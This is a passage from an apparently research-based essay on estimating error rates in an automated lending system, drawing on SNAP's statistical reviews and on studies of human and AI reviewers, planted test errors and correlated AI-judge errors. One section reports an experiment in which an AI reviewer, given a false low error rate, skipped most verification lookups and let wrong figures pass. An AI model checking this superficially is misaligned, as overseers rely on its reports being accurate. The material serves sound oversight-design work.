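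A difference counts as an error only if it exceeds a tolerance, which is $58 in 2026. USDA adds overpayments and underpayments together instead of letting them cancel out. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million, pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays others by $300,000 and underpays some by $100,000, for an error rate of 6%. The rate excludes wrongful refusals, so a fault like the one affecting the lender's parents would not change it. States review a separate sample of refusals and terminated cases.

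Federal reviewers then check some of the states' work. Under eCFR's *Federal monitoring*, they re-review at least 400 completed cases in the largest states and 150 in the smallest, and an arbitrator settles disagreements if the state asks. The formula in eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance* uses these second reviews to correct the first:

corrected average error = *y* + *b*(*X* − *x*)

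Here *y* is the average overpayment that federal reviewers found in the cases they rechecked, *x* is the state's average for those same cases, and *X* is the state's average for its full sample. The factor *b* measures how much federal findings rise with state findings. In an invented example, federal reviewers find an average overpayment of $12 in cases where the state found $9, and the state's average for its full sample is $10. By the state's figures, the average overpayment was $1 lower in the rechecked cases than in the full sample. If *b* is 0.9, the corrected average is $12 + 0.9 × $1 = $12.90. With an average benefit of $200, the overpayment rate is 6.45%. USDA does the same for underpayments and adds the two rates.

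Shekhar and colleagues use AI scores in a similar way. They combine many cheap, imperfect judgements, which reduce the effect of chance, with a few better ones that remove the bias. The lender could have a senior reviewer reread 400 of its 2,000 files, including files that the first reviewer passed. But at an error rate of 1%, those 400 files would contain about four errors, too few for a reliable correction. At 10%, they would contain about 40.

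The regulations also discourage states from leaving difficult cases unfinished. If a state completes less than 98% of its required sample, USDA raises each of its two error rates by 2 × (1 − completion rate) × the rate's standard error. If a state completes 90% and a rate's standard error is one percentage point, USDA adds 0.2 points to that rate.

For the 2025 fiscal year, USDA (2026) announced a national error rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments. The national estimate is fairly precise. For the year to September 2022, the government's payment-accuracy page on the *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* gives a margin of error of 0.49 percentage points either way. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate from USDA's figures that the margin for a typical state is about 2.2 points.

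That margin will soon affect how much states pay. From October 2027, states must generally pay 5% of benefit costs if their error rate is at least 6%, 10% if it is at least 8%, and 15% if it is at least 10%, though some states with very high rates get a delay. The 5% and 10% bands are each two percentage points wide, less than half the width of a typical state's interval. Illinois had an estimated rate of 9.91% in 2023, with a standard error of one percentage point. If its true rate was exactly 9.91%, a new sample would have had a 51% chance of landing in the 10% band and a 46% chance of landing in the 15% band. Bauer and Schanzenbach want Congress to repeal the policy, but their point about chance does not depend on that view.

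An older SNAP penalty, still in force, allows for chance. A state owes money only if, for at least the second year in a row, there is a 95% statistical probability that its rate exceeds 105% of the national figure. The lender's threshold of 20 works similarly, because 20 is the smallest count whose 95% interval lies entirely above the normal average of 12. Such a rule seldom penalizes anyone for bad luck, but it misses more poor performers than a rule that ignores chance.

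### When the reviewers had a reason to find less

SNAP's reviews were biased despite its careful statistics. States once received bonuses for low error rates and penalties for high ones, and their own employees did the first review. In 2015, the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that private consultants had taught state reviewers to eliminate errors from their results. When reviewers found an error, they looked for further payslips or unreported expenses that would offset it, but they didn't do this for cases that looked correct. In one case, a committee that included a consultant helped cut an overpayment from $164 to $84.

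In seven of the eight states the inspectors visited, the reported error rate fell by an average of 55% between the year before the state hired a consultant and the year after. Wisconsin's dropped from 7.38% to 1.11%. USDA's food agency objected that other factors could have lowered the rates, but the inspectors found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained such sudden drops. One state's SNAP director called the bias an "inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money".

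The federal re-review should have exposed this, since the formula corrects for any error that federal reviewers find and state reviewers don't, but the inspectors judged the re-review inadequate. This may be partly because federal reviewers start from the household's records and the state's own review file, and interviews are optional. If the state's file contains an explanation for the error, the federal reviewer may accept it.

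USDA's internal 2016 memo *SNAP QC Update* found "unacceptable bias" in the process and said the department expected to assign error rates to some states. USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* reports that the department ultimately couldn't validate the data from 42 of 53 state agencies and published no national rate for 2015. It also suspended the 2016 rate (USDA, 2018). Eight states had reported rates of 1.16% or lower for 2014. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* found that seven of them had been clients of the same consultancy, and USDA later found problems in all eight.

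When USDA resumed publishing the national SNAP error rate, the figure for 2017 was 6.3%, compared with 3.66% for 2014. FERN's *USDA says SNAP error rate is higher than previously reported* notes that USDA attributed the apparent increase to better measurement. The 2.6-point difference is more than five times the margin of error the government gave for its 2022 estimate. Reviewing four times as many cases would have halved the random error but left the bias unchanged, because the same reviewers would have checked the additional files.

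## Arranging the review and testing the reviewers

The lender has to arrange the work so that its reviewers look for errors instead of explaining them away, as SNAP's did, and then test whether they find them. A session in its quality team could go like this:

1. The reviewer opens a file that contains the applicant's original documents but not the software's score or decision.
2. The reviewer works out income and debts, applies the lender's policy, and records a decision and how likely it is to be right.
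3. The screen then shows what the software decided and why.
4. The reviewer agrees or objects, and gives a short reason either way.
5. A second reviewer, who cannot see the first verdict, reads every file with an objection and a random selection of the others.
6. If the lender made up the file as a test, the reviewer learns this at once, before anyone contacts an applicant.

### Judging before the software's answer appears

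Hiding the score at first keeps reviewers from shifting their own estimates towards it. Researchers use the term *cognitive forcing function* for a design that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that such designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in single decisions. But in an experiment where 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. They were least effective for participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

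People also dislike being slowed down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome, and that too much disruption can make performance worse. If an independent judgement adds five minutes to each file, reviewing 2,000 files a month takes another 167 hours, slightly more than one employee's monthly hours.

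For a quality team, hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a verdict is probably worthwhile, because the first verdict is useful evidence. If a reviewer writes "refuse", sees a score of 85 and switches to "approve", the lender has a record of the switch and can check later which verdict was right. The case for doing this on every file is weaker for an analyst working through a long queue of referrals. The lender could hide the score on one referral in five and compare the results with the rest.

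It is hard to hide the automated decision from the reviewer completely. A refused applicant's file may contain the refusal letter, so someone has to remove it from the reviewer's copy.

### What the reviewer sees and writes

An explanation of the software's decision may not help the reviewer. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This suggests that the screen should make checking easier, for example by showing the income the software used beside the payslip it came from. The reviewer could then spot a doubled figure in seconds, which they couldn't do if the screen said only that "income" contributed 12 points to the score.

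Many firms require a written reason only when a reviewer overrides the system, which makes agreeing easier. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. When participants who flagged a wrong figure also had to supply the right one, they engaged less and accepted more wrong figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement, which would remove the difference in effort. Beck and colleagues did not test that remedy, and it would add work. Two minutes of writing per file comes to 67 hours a month, nearly half of one employee's time. Firms could instead require a number, such as the monthly income the reviewer calculated, which is quicker to enter than a sentence and harder to copy from the last file.

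### Time, rotation and pay

*Counting the Bandages* borrows a formula from search theory for the chance that a checker finds an error within *t* minutes:

share of errors found = 1 − e^(−*t*/κ)

Here κ is the average time a reviewer takes to find an error when there is one. Reviewers find fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before. If the lender's reviewers find 60% of errors in fifteen minutes, κ is about 16 minutes, and they would find 84% in thirty minutes.

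With a fixed number of staff, however, slower review means the team reviews fewer files. The table compares three ways to use the team's 500 hours a month. The last two columns assume that a reviewer needs five minutes to open and understand a file before finding anything.

| Minutes per file | Files read | Detection rate | Errors found | Detection rate with set-up time | Errors found with set-up time |
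|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 4,000 | 37% | 15 | 20% | 8 |
| 15 | 2,000 | 60% | 12 | 60% | 12 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 84% | 8 | 90% | 9 |

Reviewers find the most errors by reading many files quickly, unless each file takes set-up time, in which case fifteen minutes per file is close to the best choice. The lender can't know which column describes its team until it has timed reviewers on files with known errors. Even if fast reading finds more errors, the lender then has to estimate the error rate using a low detection rate, which is hard to measure precisely.

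The lender should also be careful about what it tells reviewers about the software's accuracy. In the same paper's experiment, the author told AI reviewers that the drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they really were. The reviewers then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may react less sharply, but a manager who tells them in training that the system is 99.9% accurate risks a similar effect.

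There is less evidence on rotation. In American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney proposes moving AI reviews between teams, bringing in outside experts, and naming a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes others missed. These suggestions are sensible, but he does not appear to have tested them. Beck and colleagues found that attitude to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors did, and that sceptics detected more errors. That supports having some sceptics on the team, though assigning someone the role for a week may not make them more sceptical. Rotation also has the drawback that every newcomer has to learn the lending policy. The best version for the lender may be to have reviewers spend some weeks deciding ordinary applications from scratch, which would also keep them familiar with normal files.

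A speed target rewards reviewers for agreeing with the automated decision, and a bonus for each override rewards them for spurious objections. Rewarding the quality of oversight, as the Financial Stability Board suggests, may achieve less than hoped, because a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Its participants were online workers doing one short task, so a career incentive might do more. I still expect removing a speed target to help more than adding a bonus.

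Reviewers' motivation also depends on the work itself. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to check answers where they thought the AI was weak, answers with borderline marks, or answers that were enjoyable to grade. Reviewers given a random sample can't choose their files this way, so the lender has to explain why they must read dull ones. Participants also wanted contact with other overseers, which the lender can allow once both reviewers have recorded their verdicts.

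### Adding a second reviewer

Whether a second reviewer helps depends on how the lender combines the verdicts. In the student experiment by Epping and colleagues, participants missed 51.1% of cancerous blood cells when 10% of the cells were cancerous. Majority voting raised that miss rate, but it helped when cancerous cells were more common.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people label medical images in contests for small prizes. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. A third of all the images were test images, and users learned the right answer after labeling each one. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the test images for some users and 50% for others. Half the groups answered yes or no, and half gave a probability.

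Users whose test images were half cancerous missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. When 20% of the test images were cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of cancerous cells, whether they gave yes-or-no answers or probabilities. Combining nine yes-or-no answers per image reduced misses to 28%, and averaging nine probabilities reduced them much further.

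Epping and colleagues also corrected the probabilities with a formula fitted to the test images:

ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = α × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + β

Here *p* is the stated probability, *f* is the corrected one, and α and β describe how far the answers tend to be off. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.67, a stated 36% becomes 75%. Correcting each person's answers separately made the results worse, and individuals then missed about 60% of the cancerous images. But when the researchers also corrected the group's average, misses fell to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. The averages of the individually corrected answers had been far too low. About three-quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were cancerous, and the second correction moved many of these above 50%.

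An image-recognition model trained on the yes-or-no labels also reproduced the mistakes, missing 24% of cancerous cells. If a lender retrains its credit model on its reviewers' verdicts, the model could likewise learn to miss the problems they miss.

The task was classifying blood cells, which takes one look at one picture, and cancerous cells were twenty times as common as errors are at the lender, so I don't expect the 9% to carry over to loan files. The result about voting should still apply because it follows from arithmetic. If two reviewers each detect 60% of errors independently and the lender acts only when both object, it catches 36% of errors. If one objection is enough to send the file to a third person, it catches 84%, but false alarms rise from 1% to about 2% of sound files.

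Real reviewers are not independent, since the same errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the errors are obvious and half are subtle, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of detecting an obvious error and a 30% chance of detecting a subtle one. Each reviewer still detects 60% on average, but two together detect only 75%.

A second reviewer may also check less carefully after seeing that a colleague has already reviewed the file. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search simulated mammograms alone or in pairs, one after the other. Second inspectors searched for significantly less time when they could see the first inspector's marks, but did not reduce their effort when the marks were hidden. Pairs found more than people working alone in both versions, so a second check helped even when the first inspector's marks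 were visible. But Cymek also describes a study of document checking, a task closer to reviewing loan files, in which people who followed a very reliable first checker spent less time and missed more errors.

The lender should therefore hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second. Rereading all 2,000 files would take three to four more employees, so it makes sense to reread only the files with objections, those where the first reviewer was unsure, and a random sample of the rest.

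### Planted errors

The lender can't learn from any of these arrangements how many errors its reviewers miss. It can find this out by mixing *planted errors*, cases with a known wrong decision, in with the real cases.

Airports have for years tested baggage screeners with software that projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport found 88% of these images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

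Planted targets can also make people better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues had students search for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, scattering known targets among the real trials raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant change in false alarms. But in another, with two possible targets, students who saw only one of them in the planted trials got no better at finding the other. If the lender plants only doubled incomes, its reviewers may get better at spotting doubled incomes but not other errors.

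Testing reviewers with planted errors is still mostly a proposal in banking. Coney suggests that banks inject errors into AI outputs, track who catches them, and share the results with the team anonymously. *Human review*, a toolkit from the British data regulator (ICO), lists a variant called "mystery shopping", in which a firm supplies deliberately misleading information to test whether the reviewer's input is meaningful.

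Suppose the lender adds 100 planted errors to its 2,000 random files. The files now contain 120 wrong decisions out of 2,100, so the share of wrong cases rises from 1% to about 5.7%. The extra reading takes 25 hours a month. Since people miss fewer errors when errors are more common, planting them should raise the detection rate somewhat, and the rate may fall back if the lender stops.

If ten people share the work, each sees about ten planted errors. A reviewer who finds 6 of 10 has a measured detection rate of 60%, but the 95% interval runs from 26% to 88%, too wide to tell a poor reviewer from an excellent one. If the ten together find 60 of 100, the interval is 50% to 70%. The lender can get a useful estimate of its team's detection rate in a month, but needs most of a year to estimate one reviewer's rate as precisely.

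Epping and colleagues advise using separate test cases for measuring people and for training them. Errors should be about as common in the measuring set as in real work, while the training set can contain many more. The lender could give each reviewer ten practice files a week, half of them wrong, and provide the answers afterwards. It could also plant fewer errors in the ordinary work to measure reviewers, though it would have to pool several months of results.

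### What can go wrong with fake cases

A planted case might reach a customer, because step 4 may lead a reviewer to phone an employer, send a letter or reverse a loan. The lender should build planted cases from altered copies with invented names, keep them in the review system only, and tell the reviewer that a case was planted as soon as they give their verdict. Planting cases among referrals is riskier, because the analyst's verdict on a referral takes effect. At the end of the month, someone should confirm that all 100 planted cases have been removed. If they stay in the count, it rises from 12 real errors to 72, and the lender appears to have found errors in 3.4% of its files.

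Staff may learn to recognise the fakes. In Riz à Porta and colleagues' study, screeners judged that 34% of the planted images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. In lending, reviewers might recognise a fake by a round income, an old form or an employer whose name appears every month. If reviewers recognise 20 of the 100 fakes and find 60% of the others, they score 68% without being any better at finding real errors.

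Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, even when reviewers can't tell they were planted. The natural source is a list of past mistakes, but that list leaves out the errors everyone missed. If reviewers find 80% of planted errors and only 60% of real ones, the lender will estimate an error rate of 0.75% instead of 1% from the 12 errors they find each month. It can reduce this bias by planting mistakes that came to light through complaints, appeals or credit-bureau records instead of through review. It should also include omissions, such as an unrecorded allowance. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study of AI-drafted patient messages in which physicians missed omissions about as often as they missed wrong statements.

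Planted errors must also be clear enough for experts to agree on. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians judged whether each of the same 50 AI decisions contained an error. Their agreement was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If credit experts would disagree about a file, a reviewer who passes it hasn't necessarily missed an error. Two senior staff should agree on each planted error, and on the policy rule it breaks, before the lender uses it.

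Finally, reviewers may resent the tests, particularly if managers read too much into the results. Suppose ten reviewers each have a true detection rate of 60%, and each is given ten planted errors in a month. There is a 43% chance that at least one will find three or fewer by chance. A manager who reprimands that person will teach the others to look for planted errors. It is fairer to tell staff beforehand that the lender plants errors, publish only the team's result each month, and act on an individual's score only after many cases.

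### What a 0.5% override rate can mean

Suppose reviewers override 10 of the 2,000 randomly selected decisions in a month, a rate of 0.5%, and a senior colleague confirms that the software was wrong in all ten cases. The rate may be low because the software makes few errors or because the reviewers barely check its decisions.

| | Excellent system | Absent scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in 2,000 files | 11 | 100 |
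| Detection rate | 90% | 10% |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Planted errors found, of 100 | about 90 | about 10 |
| Errors left in 200 approved files | 0.1 on average | 9 on average |

Managers can't tell from the override rate alone whether reviewers catch most errors or miss most of them, but they can find out by testing reviewers with planted errors. If reviewers find 90 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is 82% to 95%. If they find 10, it is 5% to 18%. With an override rate of 0.5% in both cases, the lender would divide by the detection rate and estimate that 0.56% of decisions are wrong in the first case and 5% in the second.

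Time per case is weaker evidence. An average of one minute would show that nobody is reading the documents, but an average of fifteen minutes fits either column, since a reviewer can leave a file open and do something else. A log of which documents the reviewer opened is more informative. The probabilities from step 2 are also more informative, and the lender can compare them with the answers on planted errors. Coney suggests a similar check and regards high confidence with low accuracy as a sign of complacency.

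A blind second review of approved files would also separate the two columns, because a careful second reader would find several of the nine errors. It works less well in the lender's usual situation, where the error rate is 1% and the detection rate is 60%, because 200 approved files then contain fewer than one missed error on average. To test its reviewers on 100 real errors, the lender would have to reread about 10,000 random files, which would take 2,500 hours instead of 25.

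The lender should still reread some approved files, because they contain real errors and the planted ones may be unrepresentative. Suppose reviewers find 90 of 100 planted errors, but a second reader finds nine confirmed errors in 200 approved files. The planted errors are then probably too easy to find or too easy to recognise as planted, and the lender should not use the 90% to estimate its error rate.

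## Using AI to review the remaining decisions

Even if the lender tests its reviewers carefully, nobody reads the other 98,000 decisions each month. A second AI system could read all of them, decide each case independently, and flag every decision that differed from its own. People would then check a sample of the flagged files and a sample of the rest. The Financial Stability Board's draft accepts some monitoring by AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with "AI as a judge", in which one AI system assesses another.

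### What full coverage is worth

Having people read all 100,000 files would cost about $1 million a month at $40 an hour. AI is far cheaper. In an experiment for *Counting the Bandages*, Solomon Lijo ran 540 sessions in which AI models drafted or checked short company briefs. At list prices, the sessions would have cost $9.27, less than two cents each. If a loan file cost ten times as much to review, the lender would pay about $17,000 a month. An AI reviewer also doesn't tire towards the end of a shift, and the lender can program the process to open every document.

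Suppose the second AI, like the lending software, would decide 1% of the lender's files wrongly, and that both make the same mistake on 300 files. The second AI misses those 300 errors. It flags the software's other 700 errors, along with 700 correct decisions that it would have gotten wrong. That makes 1,400 flags, or 1.4% of all decisions, and half of the flags are correct.

People could check all 1,400 flags in 350 hours. If they recognised and corrected every real error, the catch rate would be 70%, compared with 1.2% for the lender's random sample. No other change considered so far would catch nearly as many errors, but this result depends on the two systems sharing only 300 errors.

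### How often models make the same mistake

If two systems have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of cases on which both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 1% and no correlation, both systems would be wrong on only 10 of the 100,000 files. The assumed 300 correspond to a correlation of about 0.29.

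That figure is plausible for two language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models on the same true and false claims, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their errors on the false ones. About 13% of the false claims were accepted by both models in a pair. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim, because that also depends on each model's error rate.

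Other researchers have found more overlap in models' errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

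Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. Some of these items were ambiguous even to people, which may exaggerate the overlap. But *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similar overlap on maths problems with definite answers. All 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

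These studies compare language models with one another. The lender's software is a scoring model with some fixed rules, and it may share fewer errors with a language model because it works differently. Shared data could cancel that advantage. If the second AI reads the applicant's income from the same database field, it will accept the doubled figure too. If it receives income after the faulty rule has removed parental allowance, it will agree with all 400 wrongful refusals. So giving the second AI the original payslips and the written lending policy probably matters more than buying it from a different developer.

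Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that needs no human verdicts. The lender could ask each AI reviewer whether an applicant's income meets the policy minimum, and separately whether it falls below it. A reviewer that answers yes to both must have made a mistake. The test can't detect a reviewer that is consistently wrong, such as one that reads the doubled income and bases both answers on it.

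### People who oversee two systems

A second AI may also make the human reviewers less careful. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that if people check a system every day and find nothing wrong, "your brain will tune out". In the example, the 98,600 files that the second AI passes contain only 300 errors, so 0.3% of them are wrong instead of 1%. For the ideal reviewer described earlier, with a *d*′ of 2 and a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, this drop in the error rate would lower the detection rate from 58% to about 35%. The remaining errors are probably also harder to spot, since two systems have already missed them.

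The lender can counter this by mixing flagged and passed files in one queue without labels. If reviewers read 400 flagged files and 1,600 passed ones, about 10% of the decisions in the queue are wrong, and the same ideal reviewer would detect about 92% of errors of equal difficulty. Real reviewers adjust less than the ideal one, so both changes should be smaller for them. Hiding the second AI's verdict also makes it harder for reviewers to rely on it, as Cymek's second inspectors seem to have relied on the first inspectors when they could see their marks.

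### When checking pays

Lijo's model weighs the time a reviewer spends checking against the cost of the errors that get through. Let *q* be the share of cases that are wrong, *c* the cost of a missed error in minutes of work, and *R* the minutes needed to repair one. As before, κ is the average number of minutes a reviewer takes to find an error. The expected cost of checking a case for *V* minutes is

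*V* + *q*(1 − e^(−*V*/κ))*R* + *q*e^(−*V*/κ)*c*

It is lowest when the last minute of checking saves exactly one minute of later cost. The best checking time is then

*V* = κ × ln(*q*/*q*†), with *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

Checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above *q*†. The best amount of checking then always leaves errors in a share *q*† of cases, however good the software is.

An error on one of the lender's large loans costs $20,000, or 30,000 minutes of staff time at $40 an hour. The lender's reviewers have a κ of about 16 minutes, so *q*† is about 0.055% if repairs take little time. A reviewer should spend about 48 minutes on each file if 1% of decisions are wrong, but only about 10 minutes if 0.1% are wrong. In both cases, about 0.055% of files are still wrong after review, so better software saves time without improving the final decisions. An error on an ordinary loan costs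 $1,000, which raises *q*† to 1.1%. At either error rate, human checking of these loans isn't worth its cost until something cheaper, such as an AI flag, picks out the files that are more likely to be wrong.

The model also implies that trusting software too much is worse than trusting it too little. On a large loan, a reviewer who thinks the software's error rate is 0.1% when it is really 1% saves 38 minutes of checking but causes later losses worth about 147 minutes. A reviewer who thinks the rate is 10% loses about 23 minutes overall.

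Lijo tested part of this in the experiment described earlier, in which an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked briefs against company filings. Lijo instructed it to count each of nine possible lookups as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as ten hours lost. 30% of the briefs contained a planted error, but when Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did, it skipped most of its lookups and let wrong figures through in 22.5% of briefs.

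The reviewer skipped checks because it was given a false error rate. At the stated rate of 3%, its instructions made skipping sensible, because nine lookups took 27 minutes and the expected loss from not checking was only 18 minutes. Telling the reviewer to treat the rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

The reviewer was a single AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, so the result is not direct evidence about people. It does show that an AI reviewer's attention can vary. The lender can address this more easily than it could with staff, by having a program require every lookup. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the brief.

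### A simulation of food-assistance payments

Chohlas-Wood compared three ways of checking SNAP cases before the benefits go out. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by chance of error, and staff search the riskiest ones. In AI-only review, staff check specific problems an AI has flagged. In combined review, staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

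The simulation uses errors that SNAP's quality-control reviewers found in 2024. It assumes that searching one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. Checking a flag takes five minutes and has an 80% chance of correcting a real error. The simulation also assumes that 80% of the AI's flags are right.

Risk-based review could bring 25 of the 27 high-error jurisdictions below the 6% threshold, and combined review could bring 26, compared with 19 for AI-only review. Where risk-based and combined review both succeeded, the median jurisdiction paid about seven times as much for risk-based review as for combined review.

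Much of the cost advantage follows from the assumptions. Checking a flag corrects an error 64% of the time, so staff correct about 7.7 errors an hour. If one in ten of the parts searched in risk-based review contained an error, staff would correct 0.3 an hour. Chohlas-Wood also generated the simulated AI's flags from errors already on record, without having an AI read the case files, and left out the cost of building the system. Combined review remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when he varied the assumptions one at a time, including the AI's detection rate, so the ranking is more believable than the factor of seven. The ranking also supports having people search some unflagged cases, because AI-only review could not reach the target in eight jurisdictions.

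### Correcting the AI's count

The second AI flags 1.4% of the lender's decisions, but that isn't the error rate, because some flags are wrong and some errors have no flag. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a way to correct it. People judge a random sample of the cases, and the firm subtracts the AI's average overstatement in that sample from the AI's rate for all cases:

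corrected rate = AI's rate for all cases − (AI's rate in the sample − people's rate in the sample)

Suppose the AI flags 28 files in the random sample of 2,000, and people find 20 errors in the same files. The AI has overstated the number of errors by 8, or 0.4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 1.4% − 0.4% = 1.0%.

Human review alone would have given the same estimate here, since 20 in 2,000 is 1.0%. The method helps when the sample is unrepresentative by chance. If the sample contained 32 flagged files and 24 errors, human review alone would give an estimate of 1.2%. The AI's overstatement would still be 8 files, so the corrected estimate would still be 1.0%. Because the AI has read every file, the lender can tell that the sample contains too many suspicious ones and allow for it.

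The corrected estimate is unbiased however poor the AI is, provided that the sample is random and people judge it correctly. Whether it is more precise than human review alone depends on how often the AI and people disagree. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance as the sum of two terms. One reflects chance in the AI's overall rate and practically vanishes when the AI reads every file. The other is the variance of the disagreements divided by the number of files people read. The correction therefore replaces chance variation in the number of errors in the sample, here 20 on average, with chance variation in the number of disagreements. The interval narrows only if there are fewer than 20 disagreements, so the AI reviewer must be wrong less often than the lending software it checks.

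In the table, the AI always flags 1,400 decisions, but the number of the 1,000 real errors it finds varies. Human review alone would give a standard error of 0.22 percentage points.

| Errors flagged | False flags | Disagreements in 2,000 files | Standard error, plain method | Standard error, tuned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 450 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 800 | 600 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 700 | 700 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
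| 500 | 900 | 28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The last column uses the refinement in *PPI++* (2023), which gives the AI's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1 according to how well they match people's. A useless AI gets a weight near 0, which leaves the human estimate almost unchanged. For the AI that flags 700 errors, the best weight is about 0.5, and the gain in precision is about the same as from 1,000 extra human reviews.

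The lender has to estimate that weight from a sample with about 20 errors, so the real gain will be less certain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that prediction-powered inference can do worse than human verdicts alone when there are very few of them. Kohli cites a proof that no such correction can reduce the number of human verdicts needed by more than half when the AI judge is no more capable than the system it judges.

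### Why people must read files the AI passed

The lender might prefer to have people review only flagged files, where half the decisions are wrong. The table shows what it would gain and lose, assuming that the AI flags 700 of the 1,000 errors and people recognise every error they see. When people read a larger share of the flagged files than of the passed ones, the lender weights the two groups separately, as in the mixed sample described earlier.

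| Flagged files read | Passed files read | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (simple random sample) | 1,972 | 20 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 205 | 0.14 |
| 1,400 | 600 | 702 | 0.22 |
| 1,400 | 0 | 700 | No estimate |

A lender that reads only flagged files would confirm 700 errors and might report an error rate of 0.7%. It would have no evidence about the 300 errors that both systems missed. If a new fault added another 1,000 errors of that kind, the number of flags would not change. Reading 600 passed files is a weak safeguard, because they contain fewer than two errors on average and have a 16% chance of containing none. Reading 400 flagged and 1,600 passed files gives the most precise estimate in the table and still finds ten times as many errors as a simple random sample. The lender could add reviewers to clear the other 1,000 flags, which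 would take 250 hours a month.

All these estimates treat people's verdicts as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that mistakes in the human verdicts also distort the measured accuracy of the AI. If the lender's reviewers miss 40% of errors in a simple random sample, the corrected rate will come out near 0.6% instead of 1.0%, and the lender will still have to divide it by the reviewers' 60% detection rate. The distortion is harder to notice if reviewers see the AI's verdict first and copy it. They would never disagree with the AI, so the correction would be zero, and the lender would report an error rate of 1.4% with almost no apparent uncertainty.

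## Acting on what the review finds

Once the lender's reviewers find 20 errors in a month, someone has to repair both the software and the decisions it has already made.

### One alarm from start to close

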